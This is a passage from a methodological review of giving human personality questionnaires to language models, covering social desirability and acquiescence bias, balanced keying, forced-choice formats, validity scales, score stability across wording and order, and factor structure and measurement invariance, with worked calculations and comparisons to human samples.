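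This criticism applies only partly to the persona results of Serapio-García and colleagues. They also used the IPIP-NEO, whose scales are nearly balanced, so this kind of bias lowers alpha. The alphas of .95 and above for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B must therefore come from the content of the answers, although the prompts supplied much of that content. A strong bias could explain the negative alphas of some base models. The two sets of findings are compatible because a model can play many personas consistently and still show little personality of its own without an assigned persona.

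### Social desirability

A model that always chose the most socially desirable answer would mark 5 for "Does a thorough job" and 1 for "Can be somewhat careless". The formulas would give it a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. This decomposition therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait, and even the 10% to 19% of the variance that Meyer and colleagues attribute to the trait may partly reflect how flatteringly models answer. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the main difference among their 50 models was related to social desirability.

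The best-known early evidence comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP and varied how many items each prompt contained. GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait as the number rose from 1 to 20:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
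|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |

Other models shifted in the same direction. With ten items per prompt instead of one, the average shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

Salecha and colleagues suggest that the models infer that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey over 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, with only one item in the prompt, affected its answers about as much as asking five items at once. But a model that recognises a personality test also infers that it should describe a personality, and an AI assistant's usual personality is kind and calm.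 The shift in answers therefore does not show whether they became more flattering or merely more definite.

Acquiescence can't be the main cause of the shift in GPT-4's scores as the batches of questions grew. Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, so if GPT-4 had only agreed more in larger batches, its scores would have moved in the undesirable direction on four of the five traits. Instead, the scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations on average, about half as much as with the original items.

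The experiment also suggests that Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates may have been near the midpoint because they asked each item in a separate conversation. GPT-4's scores were close to 3 when it saw one item at a time. With 20 items per prompt, their models might have shown a strong shared profile instead. When they let the open models see earlier items, keying still predicted consistency between items, but the trait estimates cannot be inferred from that result.

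More recent models still change their answers a great deal when told to make a good impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 personas, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models, by amounts comparable to those of people told to fake. Because the models were instructed to fake, the study doesn't measure how much they do so unprompted.

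Hiding the purpose of a question may help less with models than with people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) studied prejudice rather than personality. They used short descriptions of people that varied several details at once, which makes the researcher's aim less obvious to human respondents. In the role of a landlord, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, and the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher.

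In a separate test with ambiguous questions, instruction-tuned models still favoured stereotypes about most of the groups. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers learned in training. If so, models could still give a learned answer to an obscurely worded personality item whenever it contains a familiar cue.

### Balanced keying

The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that a model's bias cancels out of its total score. Every BFI-2 scale is balanced this way but the BFI's openness scale is not, which is a strong reason to prefer the BFI-2 for testing models.

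A total score from equal numbers of forward and reverse items can hide response bias. A model that marks 4 on every item of a five-point scale gets an ordinary 3.0, so researchers should also report the forward and reverse means separately. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, measured the gap between these means, after reverse-scoring, on the 120-item IPIP-NEO with a seven-point response scale. Their consistency index implies an average gap of about 1.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, out of a possible 6. When the gap is this large, readers can infer little from the total about how the model answered either kind of item.

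Meyer and colleagues suggest another method, reversing the labels of the response scale for half of the items, which would avoid having to write new reverse-keyed items. Nobody seems to have tested it. Neither method removes social desirability, since desirable answers already take opposite values on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### Forced choice

Forced choice is a remedy for socially desirable responding. Okada and colleagues built 30 pairs of statements that are about equally flattering but belong to different traits. One pair consists of "Make plans and stick to them" (conscientiousness) and "Cheer people up" (extraversion). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, and the ratings of the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18. The two models' ratings of a separate set of 100 adjectives correlated .95 with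 people's ratings.

If each choice between two statements gives a point to one trait and none to the other, every respondent gets the same total, and a language model that is high on all five traits looks the same as one that is low on all five. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates how well each statement fits the respondent and treats the choice as depending on the difference in fit.

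With the forced-choice format, the instruction to make a good impression produced a significant shift in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with all 45 on rating scales. Forced choice recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less accurately, though most correlations with those traits stayed above .50. The comparison was slightly unfair to forced choice, which collected 30 answers instead of 60.

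Li and colleagues also favour forced choice, partly because their models scored .78 to .93 for consistency with it and mostly below .80 with rating scales. The two sets of scores are not comparable. The forced-choice index is how often a model ranks two statements the same way across six presentation orders, and a model choosing at random would score about .66.

Forced choice prevents a model from agreeing with every statement, but the model can still favour the first statement or the letter B. Response bias dominated the answers in the lottery tasks, which were also forced choices. Researchers therefore need to present each pair in both orders, or at least put each trait equally often in each position.

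### Validity scales

Some questionnaires include extra scales for detecting untrustworthy answers, such as social desirability scales. These do little to correct people's scores, and models' answers to them are hard to interpret. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an item from one of them, the Marlowe–Crowne scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". When a person answers "true" to many such items, it suggests they are exaggerating. A model may have been trained to admit mistakes, so its "true" could be accurate, flattering or a repetition of what its developer wanted.

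Checks for inconsistent answers transfer better to language models, because they do not depend on what is normal for a person. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has two, which compare answers to pairs of related items. One detects a habit of answering "true" or "false" regardless of content, and the other detects contradictory answers in general. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the 567-item MMPI-2 to models playing various characters. They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" to 96% of the items. They also judged results untrustworthy when a model scored above 80, the traditional limit for people, on the second check.

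The MMPI's Lie and Defensiveness scales, which are meant to detect respondents who present themselves too favourably, are harder to use with models. Vasiliuk and colleagues report a Lie score of 67 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 54 for the base version. But they calculated their norms from models, with 50 as the average, so a score of 67 means that the chat version described itself more favourably than most models did. The average score would be 50 even if all models described themselves too favourably.

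Response bias can also distort the Lie and Defensiveness scales. Nearly all of their items add to the score when answered "false", so a model that answers "true" to almost everything will look unusually frank. Falcon-7B Instruct scored 38 on the Lie scale and 36 on the Defensiveness scale, both well below average. Researchers should therefore check for inconsistent answers first, and interpret the other validity scales only for models that pass.

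## Stability of a model's scores across wording, order and time

A model that answers consistently within one questionnaire may still answer differently the next time. Researchers usually check stability in people by retesting them some weeks later, but this check can give a nearly perfect result for a language model and mean very little.

### What counts as a retest

As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes, repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero gives near-perfect agreement, even from a model that marks 4 for every item. At higher temperatures, repeating the prompt shows how much random sampling affects the answers, and a researcher can reduce that effect as far as needed by averaging more runs.

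Testing a person a second time is informative because their mood, recent events and memory have changed since the first session. A model starts each new conversation from the same state, so the researcher has to introduce the changes. For a questionnaire, the informative changes are to the wording of the items, their order, the order of the answer options, the preceding conversation and the version of the model. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks for agreement between differently worded prompts with the same meaning, as well as between repeated administrations.

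### The PERSIST study

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested most of these changes in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a project they call PERSIST. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open-weight models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the 44-item BFI and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main test, they asked the items one by one in a single conversation, in 250 random orders. They kept the temperature at zero so that any change in the answers would come from the order.

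Their main statistic is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. It fell as models got larger, but stayed above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even in models with over 400 billion parameters. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. Part of the drop may have occurred because larger models described themselves more favourably, often beyond the usual human range, and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

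Scale scores should vary less than single answers when the item order changes, unless all the answers shift together. If a scale score averages nine items, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, its own standard deviation would be 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 if the items shifted independently and the full 0.3 if they all shifted together.

The next table shows how other changes affected the variability of answers. The persona results come from the longer version of the paper, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025).

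| Change | Variability of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Higher |
| Paraphrasing items, compared with reordering them | Higher in models of 50B or more; no clear difference in smaller ones |
| Keeping earlier items in the conversation | Lower in models of 50B or more; much higher in smaller ones |
| Buddhist monk or teacher persona | Lower |
| Antisocial persona | No clear difference |
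| Schizophrenia persona | Higher |
| Items rewritten for models | No clear difference |

Reasoning did not make the answers more stable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that this is because models write different justifications on each run and so reach different answers. Random sampling also contributed, because they ran this test at a temperature of 0.6, as reasoning models perform poorly at zero. Sampling has many more chances to change the outcome when a model writes a long chain of reasoning than when it writes a single digit.

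The results for large models come from only four models. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below .125 with four models. Their p-values below .01 must therefore come from counting items or runs as separate observations, and they are weak evidence about large models in general. The paper's abstract reports higher variability for "misaligned personas", but the antisocial persona did not differ clearly from the ordinary assistant.

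The rewritten items test whether models' scores are unstable only because the original items were written for people. The new items produced about as much variability, so poorly suited items don't seem to fully explain the instability. However, the rewriting was loose enough to change "Is generally trusting" to "Tends to accept premises without question", which turns a virtue into a fault. Trait scores from the two versions are therefore hardly comparable, although their variability can still be compared.

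### Order and answer options in other studies

Sensitivity to item order differs between models. *CAPE* (2025) compared three orders and found stable profiles for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait.

Starting a new conversation for each item removes this effect, but not the effect of option order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the answer options on tests of sexism, racism and morality. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer on only 28% of the items in one racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 19% in a sexism test. Changing the punctuation at the end of the question had much less effect. These were small models and the tests did not measure the Big Five, but a model that favours the first option would do so on a personality questionnaire too.

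### Why other studies find stable profiles

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that the same models' scores were very stable in some respects and very unstable in others. The 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in new conversations and at a temperature of 1.0. On the five scales, the models' average scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 to .994 with those from the last 15.

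Averaging accounts for part of this agreement. The formula that converts alpha into a mean correlation between items also works for runs, and for a correlation of .965 between 15-run averages it gives

.965 / (15 − 14 × .965) = .65

as the expected correlation between two single runs. For .994 it gives .92. A researcher who ran the questionnaire once would therefore get a noticeably less reliable ranking on some scales.

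Contreras also measured the same tendencies with scenarios, in which the model chose one of four responses to a user. The models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the statements, with a mean correlation of −.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so unreliable scenario scores may have lowered the correlation. Even so, the models' scores looked stable when the same items were repeated but not when the format changed.

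Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in English and Chinese. A classifier trained on all but one run identified which model had produced the remaining run's answers about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on the other, the best results were 73% and 78%. The models therefore have recognisable answering patterns that partly persist across languages.

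Shao and colleagues also report high retest correlations, but these are profile correlations, calculated across the items within each model, so they can be high even if all models are alike. The classifier is better evidence because its task was to distinguish between the models. Some profiles were also incomplete. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 45% of the English items, even after five attempts at each.

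Scores also look stable when the differences between respondents come from personas assigned in the prompts. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between separate conversations accounted for only about 7% of the variance in self-reports.

### Months and model versions

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) ran an early test of stability over time in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, giving several questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, at two points a short time apart. Agreement between the two sets of scores was higher for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini, and also varied by questionnaire and trait. The models are now old, but the study shows that stability in one model is poor evidence of stability in another.

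Bodroža and colleagues pointed out that earlier claims of stability rested on small changes in average scores, without any retest coefficient. One example is *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the BFI every two weeks, across two versions of the model. It found no significant change and concluded that the scores were the same, but a non-significant difference does not establish that. The steady averages are still useful evidence about that model, but calculating a retest correlation across models requires scores from several models.

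After an update, a model's score for the same trait can rise on one questionnaire and fall on another. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave reworded versions of five questionnaires to models including Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the conscientiousness score fell from 4.8 to 4.4 on the BFI but rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on a 60-item IPIP-NEO. Averaging more runs of either questionnaire would not resolve this contradiction.

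Shao and colleagues repeated their tests about two months later with a differently worded prompt. GPT-5.4's scores changed little, while some other models' scores changed more. Because the wording and the date changed together, the researchers could not tell whether the prompt or an unannounced update caused the changes. Repeating the original prompt on the later date would have separated the two effects. Lin recommends that researchers report the exact model version, date and settings, which at least lets others see when a result may be out of date.

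### When the rank survives and the score does not

Suppose that four models answer an agreeableness scale under three wordings of the instructions. The scores are invented.

| Model | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Q | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| R | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| S | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Every model scores half a point higher on wording B than on wording A. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.00, but an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement would be only about .55 because it counts a shared shift as error.

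With a shared shift like this, a developer who wants the most agreeable model would choose S under either wording, and a researcher could still test whether models with higher scores write warmer replies. But comparisons with a fixed standard fail. If the human average were 3.9, one model would be above it under wording A and three under wording B. Testing an old model with A and its successor with B would show a gain of half a point even if the two models were identical.

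Only model Q's score changes between wordings A and C. The correlation between the two sets of scores is still .80, which would be a respectable retest correlation for people, but Q now ranks above R. A high correlation across many models therefore does not guarantee that two models with similar scores will stay in the same order.

The observed shifts in scores seem to be at least partly uneven across models. Shao and colleagues found that changing the language moved scores by different amounts in different models, and *CAPE* found that item order affected some models and hardly affected others. Rankings can still be fairly stable overall. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports rank-order agreement of .83 to .96 for models' Big Five scores, which is high enough to separate models that are far apart but not to rank models with similar scores.

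### People's answers shift too

People are inconsistent as well. In the research that Henry and colleagues cite, people's answers to a single item correlated about .70 after one day. If answers to an item differ between people with a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, each person's own answers vary by about √(1 − .70) ≈ 0.55 points. A large model's variation of 0.3 points is small by comparison, and it is weak support for the suggestion by Tosato and colleagues that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour.

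People's and models' scores vary for different reasons. People's answers change over time, but item order hardly affects their scores, according to earlier research that *CAPE* cites. A fixed model does not change from day to day, but reordering the questionnaire can change its answers. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores, unlike people's, were highly volatile and strongly affected by changes to the input.

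The same amount of instability also lowers reliability more when respondents are alike. Reliability is the variance of respondents' true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose the error in scale scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Reliability would be .49 / (.49 + .04) = .92 if people's true scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, but only .04 / (.04 + .04) = .50 if models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.2.

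Models may differ little from one another in their Big Five scores. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found that differences between them accounted for only 3% of the variance in these scores. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* puts the share much higher, at 24% to 52%, so the estimate depends heavily on which models and conditions a study includes. Anyone comparing two models should therefore test both under several wordings and orders, and check whether the gap between them is larger than the changes in each model's own score across those versions.

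## Factor structure and measurement invariance in human groups and in models

Even a stable agreeableness score from a model can be compared with the human average, or with another model's score, only if the items relate to agreeableness in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and test it with the factor model.

### The factor model

In its shortest form, the model is:

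x = λw + ε

Here x is a respondent's answers, w is the respondent's trait levels, and λ (lambda) is the set of loadings. The last term, ε (epsilon), is everything else that affects the answers, such as a misread word. For the BFI-2, x is a list of 60 answers, w is five numbers, and λ is a table with 60 rows and five columns.

This form measures each answer from its average. To compare groups, researchers add an intercept, τ (tau), which is the expected answer of a respondent whose trait level is zero, the reference point:

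x = τ + λw + ε

Suppose the item "Is talkative" has an intercept of 3.2, a loading of 0.7 on extraversion and no loading on the other traits. Somebody one unit above the reference point on extraversion will answer 3.2 + 0.7 = 3.9 on average, and somebody one unit below it will answer 3.2 − 0.7 = 2.5 on average.

The BFI-2's scoring key assumes that each of the 60 items loads on only one of the five traits, so 240 of the 300 loadings should be zero. Exploratory factor analysis estimates all 300 loadings and shows whether this pattern appears. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) fixes the 240 loadings at zero and tests how well this model reproduces the observed correlations.

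A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The χ² statistic grows with the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the χ² expected by chance if the model is right. The terms with a zero belong to a baseline model in which no items correlate. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least .95. They often also report the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom and should be .06 or less.

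### What each level of invariance permits

A questionnaire is fully invariant if respondents with the same trait levels have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test this in steps.

| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | The general pattern of traits |
| Metric | The sizes of the loadings as well | How strongly a trait relates to other variables |
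| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trait levels |

Suppose people and models have the same average extraversion, and the item "Is talkative" has a loading of 0.7 in both groups but an intercept of 3.0 for people and 3.5 for models. The models' average answer will be half a point higher. A researcher who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that models are 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 units more extraverted. Because the loadings are equal (metric invariance), the researcher could still compare how strongly extraversion relates to, say, the length of replies in each group.

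To test the levels of invariance, researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check whether the fit gets worse at each step. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses a common rule that allows the CFI to fall by up to .010 and the RMSEA to rise by up to .015 per step.

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) gives a successful example. Forcing the loadings to be equal across the English and Chinese versions of the scale lowered the CFI only from .974 to .971. The researchers then tested the intercepts and considered it reasonable to compare average scores.

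### Five factors and poor fit in people

Exploratory analyses of the NEO have recovered the five factors many times, but confirmatory models often fit it poorly. McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, examined this conflict in 229 adults. The NEO-PI-R's facets came close to the usual five-factor pattern, but the fit indices were not high, because many facets also load on a second factor. Warmth, for example, loads on both extraversion and agreeableness, and a strict confirmatory model sets one of those loadings to zero.

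McCrae and his colleagues preferred targeted rotation, which rotates an exploratory solution to match the standard American one as closely as possible, then measures how similar the two are. By this method, the Chinese and Japanese versions clearly reproduced the five factors. The method is more lenient than CFA because rotating towards a target improves the match even for random data. The similarity therefore has to be well above what random data would give.

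*A New Look at the Big Five Factor Structure Through Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling* (Marsh, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2010) analyzed 3,390 people's answers to the NEO-FFI with a method that lets every item load on every factor, as exploratory analysis does, but still provides fit indices and tests of invariance. It fitted better than CFA and gave factors that correlated less with one another. The lower correlations are expected, because if an item reflects two traits and the model lets it load on only one, the model can explain the item's correlations with the other trait's items only by making the two traits correlate more.

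Other questionnaires have the same difficulty. In the human samples that researchers have used as a standard for language models, the CFI was .71 for a 50-item IPIP Big Five questionnaire, .75 for the 60-item HEXACO and .81 for the Big Five items of a large BBC survey, all well below .95.

### Where the five factors do not appear

In some populations, even exploratory analysis fails to recover the five factors. For *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues gave a translation of the BFI to 632 Tsimane adults, most of whom could not read. The Tsimane live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. The scales had poor internal consistency, and exploratory analysis, confirmatory analysis and targeted rotation all failed to support the five factors. The researchers argued that two broad factors described the Tsimane better.

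Schooling and self-report don't seem to explain the five-factor model's poor fit among the Tsimane. The fit was no better among those who spoke Spanish or had attended school, or when 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves. Dropping the reverse-keyed items produced factors that resembled extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so response bias probably played some part, but the fit stayed poor.

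*Challenges to Capture the Big Five Personality Traits in Non-WEIRD Populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) analysed 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. The usual items generally failed to measure the intended traits in these surveys. They worked much better in internet surveys of 198,356 people from the same countries, so nationality can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point to response patterns, the presence of an interviewer and low levels of education.

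A CFI below .95 is hardly evidence against a language model when educated Western adults also fall below that value. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "trivial and irrelevant" to judge models by confirmatory fit or invariance, because human populations often fail such tests too. That is a good objection to fixed cut-offs, but a model can still be compared with a human sample on the same questionnaire. If the model does much worse than people, the difficulties usually found in human samples don't explain the gap.

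### Personas on the BFI-2

Sühr and colleagues made this kind of comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They began with the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and 1,015,342 human responses. For each respondent they calculated an "agree bias", the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring. The bias is about 0 for someone who describes themselves consistently and 5 − 1 = 4 for someone who marks 5 on every item.

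The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, which was extreme by human standards. The models agreed both with statements and with their opposites. The index is twice the bias estimate that Meyer and colleagues later used, so the models' scores correspond to biases of about 0.3 and 0.75 points.

For the BFI-2, Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each setting, using personas from the collection that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. In people, an exploratory analysis of the BFI-2 gives one component per trait, with high loadings for that trait's 12 items (positive for forward-keyed items, negative for reverse-keyed ones) and low loadings for the other items. No model showed this structure in any setting. GPT-4's answers partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed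 items, and GPT-3.5's showed no clear structure. With no personas and the first answer fixed in advance, Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five.

The table gives the confirmatory results for the persona settings. In each pair, the first value comes from asking all the items in one conversation and the second from asking each item in a new conversation. All values except those in the last row are averages over the five traits.

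| | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | .94 / .85 | .72 / .70 | .92 / .90 | .87 |
| CFI, one factor per trait | .49 / .47 | .74 / .51 | .78 / .74 | .79 |
| CFI, three facets per trait | .61 / .46 | .39 / .39 | .55 / .50 | .90 |
| CFI, all five traits together | .32 / .29 | .36 / .24 | .58 / .53 | .71 |

Llama 2's alpha of .94 is higher than people's, but it can't be read as the reliability of a trait score, because a single factor reproduces the correlations among the model's answers very badly.

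One-factor models of single traits fit GPT-4's answers nearly as well as people's. Models that included facets or all five traits fit GPT-4's answers less well than people's, but the evidence for this gap is weaker than the table suggests. A model with three correlated facets includes the one-factor model as a special case, so it can't fit appreciably worse. Yet GPT-4's fit fell from .78 to .55, which suggests that the facets were not free to correlate or that there was a problem with the estimation.

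The sample was also small, with only 100 questionnaires to estimate the five-trait model's 130 parameters (60 loadings, 60 error variances and 10 correlations between traits). A random sample of 100 people would have fitted worse than the large human samples did, and the human value of .71 comes from the 50-item questionnaire, not the BFI-2. The missing block structure is therefore stronger evidence than the exact CFIs.

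*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reached a similar conclusion after testing OpenAI's models with two styles of persona. The models' answers had lower loadings and higher correlations between the traits than people's answers did. GPT-4 with generic personas still fitted worse than the BBC sample, probably because of a weak neuroticism factor. Gregory Serapio-García co-wrote both this study and the most favourable one, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups of researchers.

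Persona samples sometimes produce a clear factor structure. When GPT-4 answered the ten-item BFI as 2,000 characters it had invented, the answers formed five clear components. GPT-4 had also generated the differences between those characters, so the components may reflect how it portrays human variety more than how the questionnaire works. Serapio-García and colleagues got better results than Sühr and colleagues, who suggest two possible reasons: the 300-item IPIP-NEO may suit models better than the BFI-2, or PaLM may simulate people better than the models they tested.

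### Four hundred questionnaires from one model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with 365 British adults on two personality questionnaires. Each model completed both questionnaires 401 times, without personas, at temperatures between 0 and 1. The HEXACO-60 measures six traits, and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale covers traits such as sadistic cruelty.

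Most of the planned analyses could not be completed for the models:

| | HEXACO-60 | Dark Side of Humanity Scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Impossible estimates (correlations above 1) | Answers unsuitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-4 | No solution found | Answers unsuitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No variation on some items | No variation on some items |
| People | Mediocre fit (CFI .75) | Answers suitable for factor analysis |

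Exploratory factor analysis of the HEXACO-60 gave a largely sensible structure for people, though with seven factors instead of six. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Response bias would produce this pattern if its strength varied from run to run. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures still gave no sensible structure.

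They also showed what researchers might have concluded from a simpler analysis. In people, honesty-humility correlated −.33 to −.57 with the four dark traits, as theory predicts. In GPT-4 the correlations were −.22 to −.24, and a researcher who looked only at these might have accepted them as evidence of validity. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they were about +.41, which, taken literally, would mean that its more honest runs tended to be more psychopathic. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would be alarming if the score meant the same thing in the model as in people.

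The main weakness is the choice of respondent. If each model is one individual, 401 questionnaires are 401 retests of that individual, and factors that describe differences between people need not appear in the retests. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that honesty-humility and the dark traits should correlate in the expected direction even for an individual. That doesn't follow, because the small variations in one respondent's answers may have different causes from the differences between people.

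*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) found a similar failure outside personality. None of six models reproduced the four styles that the Humor Style Questionnaire measures, and their patterns of correlation had little in common with people's. The human pattern was very similar across subsamples of participants, so it was not just due to chance.

### Differences between models

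Zierahn and colleagues treated each of 244 models, from 49 families, as one respondent. They first assessed the content of five Big Five inventories and found that the original items did not suit models well enough, but versions adapted for models did. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable in models, with correlations of at least .92, whereas the corresponding correlations in people are usually below .3. Because the adapted items suited models, unsuitable wording is a less likely explanation for this result.

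Models from the same family share much of their training, so the sample contains fewer than 244 independent respondents. Even with only 49, a correlation of .92 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly .86 to .95.

The collapse might come from mixing models with different training. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training moves scores towards the socially desirable end. Suppose half the models in a sample are base models and half are tuned, and the tuned models score four within-group standard deviations higher on each of two traits. The traits would correlate .80 across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each half. Analysing the tuned models alone would show how much of the overlap remains.

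Plisiecki and colleagues also treated each of their 50 models as one respondent. They summarised each of the 45 questionnaires by its own first factor or component, then ran a principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, on those summaries. The first component, their main dimension, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for only 12.0%. Ignoring minus signs, 32 of the 45 scores correlated above .50 with the first component.

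The 47.1% describes differences between models on these 45 summaries. It is not the share of variance in individual answers that one dimension explains, because the summaries leave out everything on a questionnaire beyond its first dimension. On the BFI-2, for example, the first component accounted for only 30.4% of the variance in the items, and the procedure kept 11 dimensions. The count of 11 is imprecise because only 39 models answered every item. With so few respondents, about 88 of the 1,770 correlations between items would exceed .32 by chance.

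Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension", because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experience. Several findings support this:

- An analysis of the items' wording linked the high end to words for bodily symptoms and emotional distress, such as "dizziness" and "despair".
- Telling models to answer as a typical human lowered the variance between them by about 61%, with some of the largest reductions on items about inner experience. A score that gave extra weight to the items with large reductions correlated .86 with the component, though both used the same answers, so some agreement was inevitable.
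- When all six properties that the psychology interns had rated entered one regression, only inner-life content (.23) and social desirability (−.41) had clear effects on an item's association with the component, in standard deviations.

Models at the high end tend to claim experiences and give less flattering answers, while models at the low end tend to do the reverse. Training could produce this pattern if developers teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But models from the same company can score far apart (5.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −7.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), which makes a deliberate company policy less likely.

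The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items were associated with the component. This is variance between items, so it does not measure how much of the difference between models comes from claims about experience. Some of the other 78% is noise, since each association was estimated from at most 50 models, and models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time when an item was repeated with an identical prompt.

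The items with the most negative associations also need careful interpretation. Seven of the ten come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". Its standard form numbers the answers from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the researchers kept that numbering, a negative correlation means that models at the high end agreed with these items more. This would fit the inner-experience reading better than the list seems to at first. The BIS/BAS has only 24 of the about 1,350 items, so the overall result would hardly change.

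The study also lacks a human comparison. Many of the 45 questionnaires concern distress, well-being and self-control, which are related in people too, so a human sample might also have a large first component. The study shows that models' scores on differently named traits overlap heavily, but not that they overlap more than people's would.

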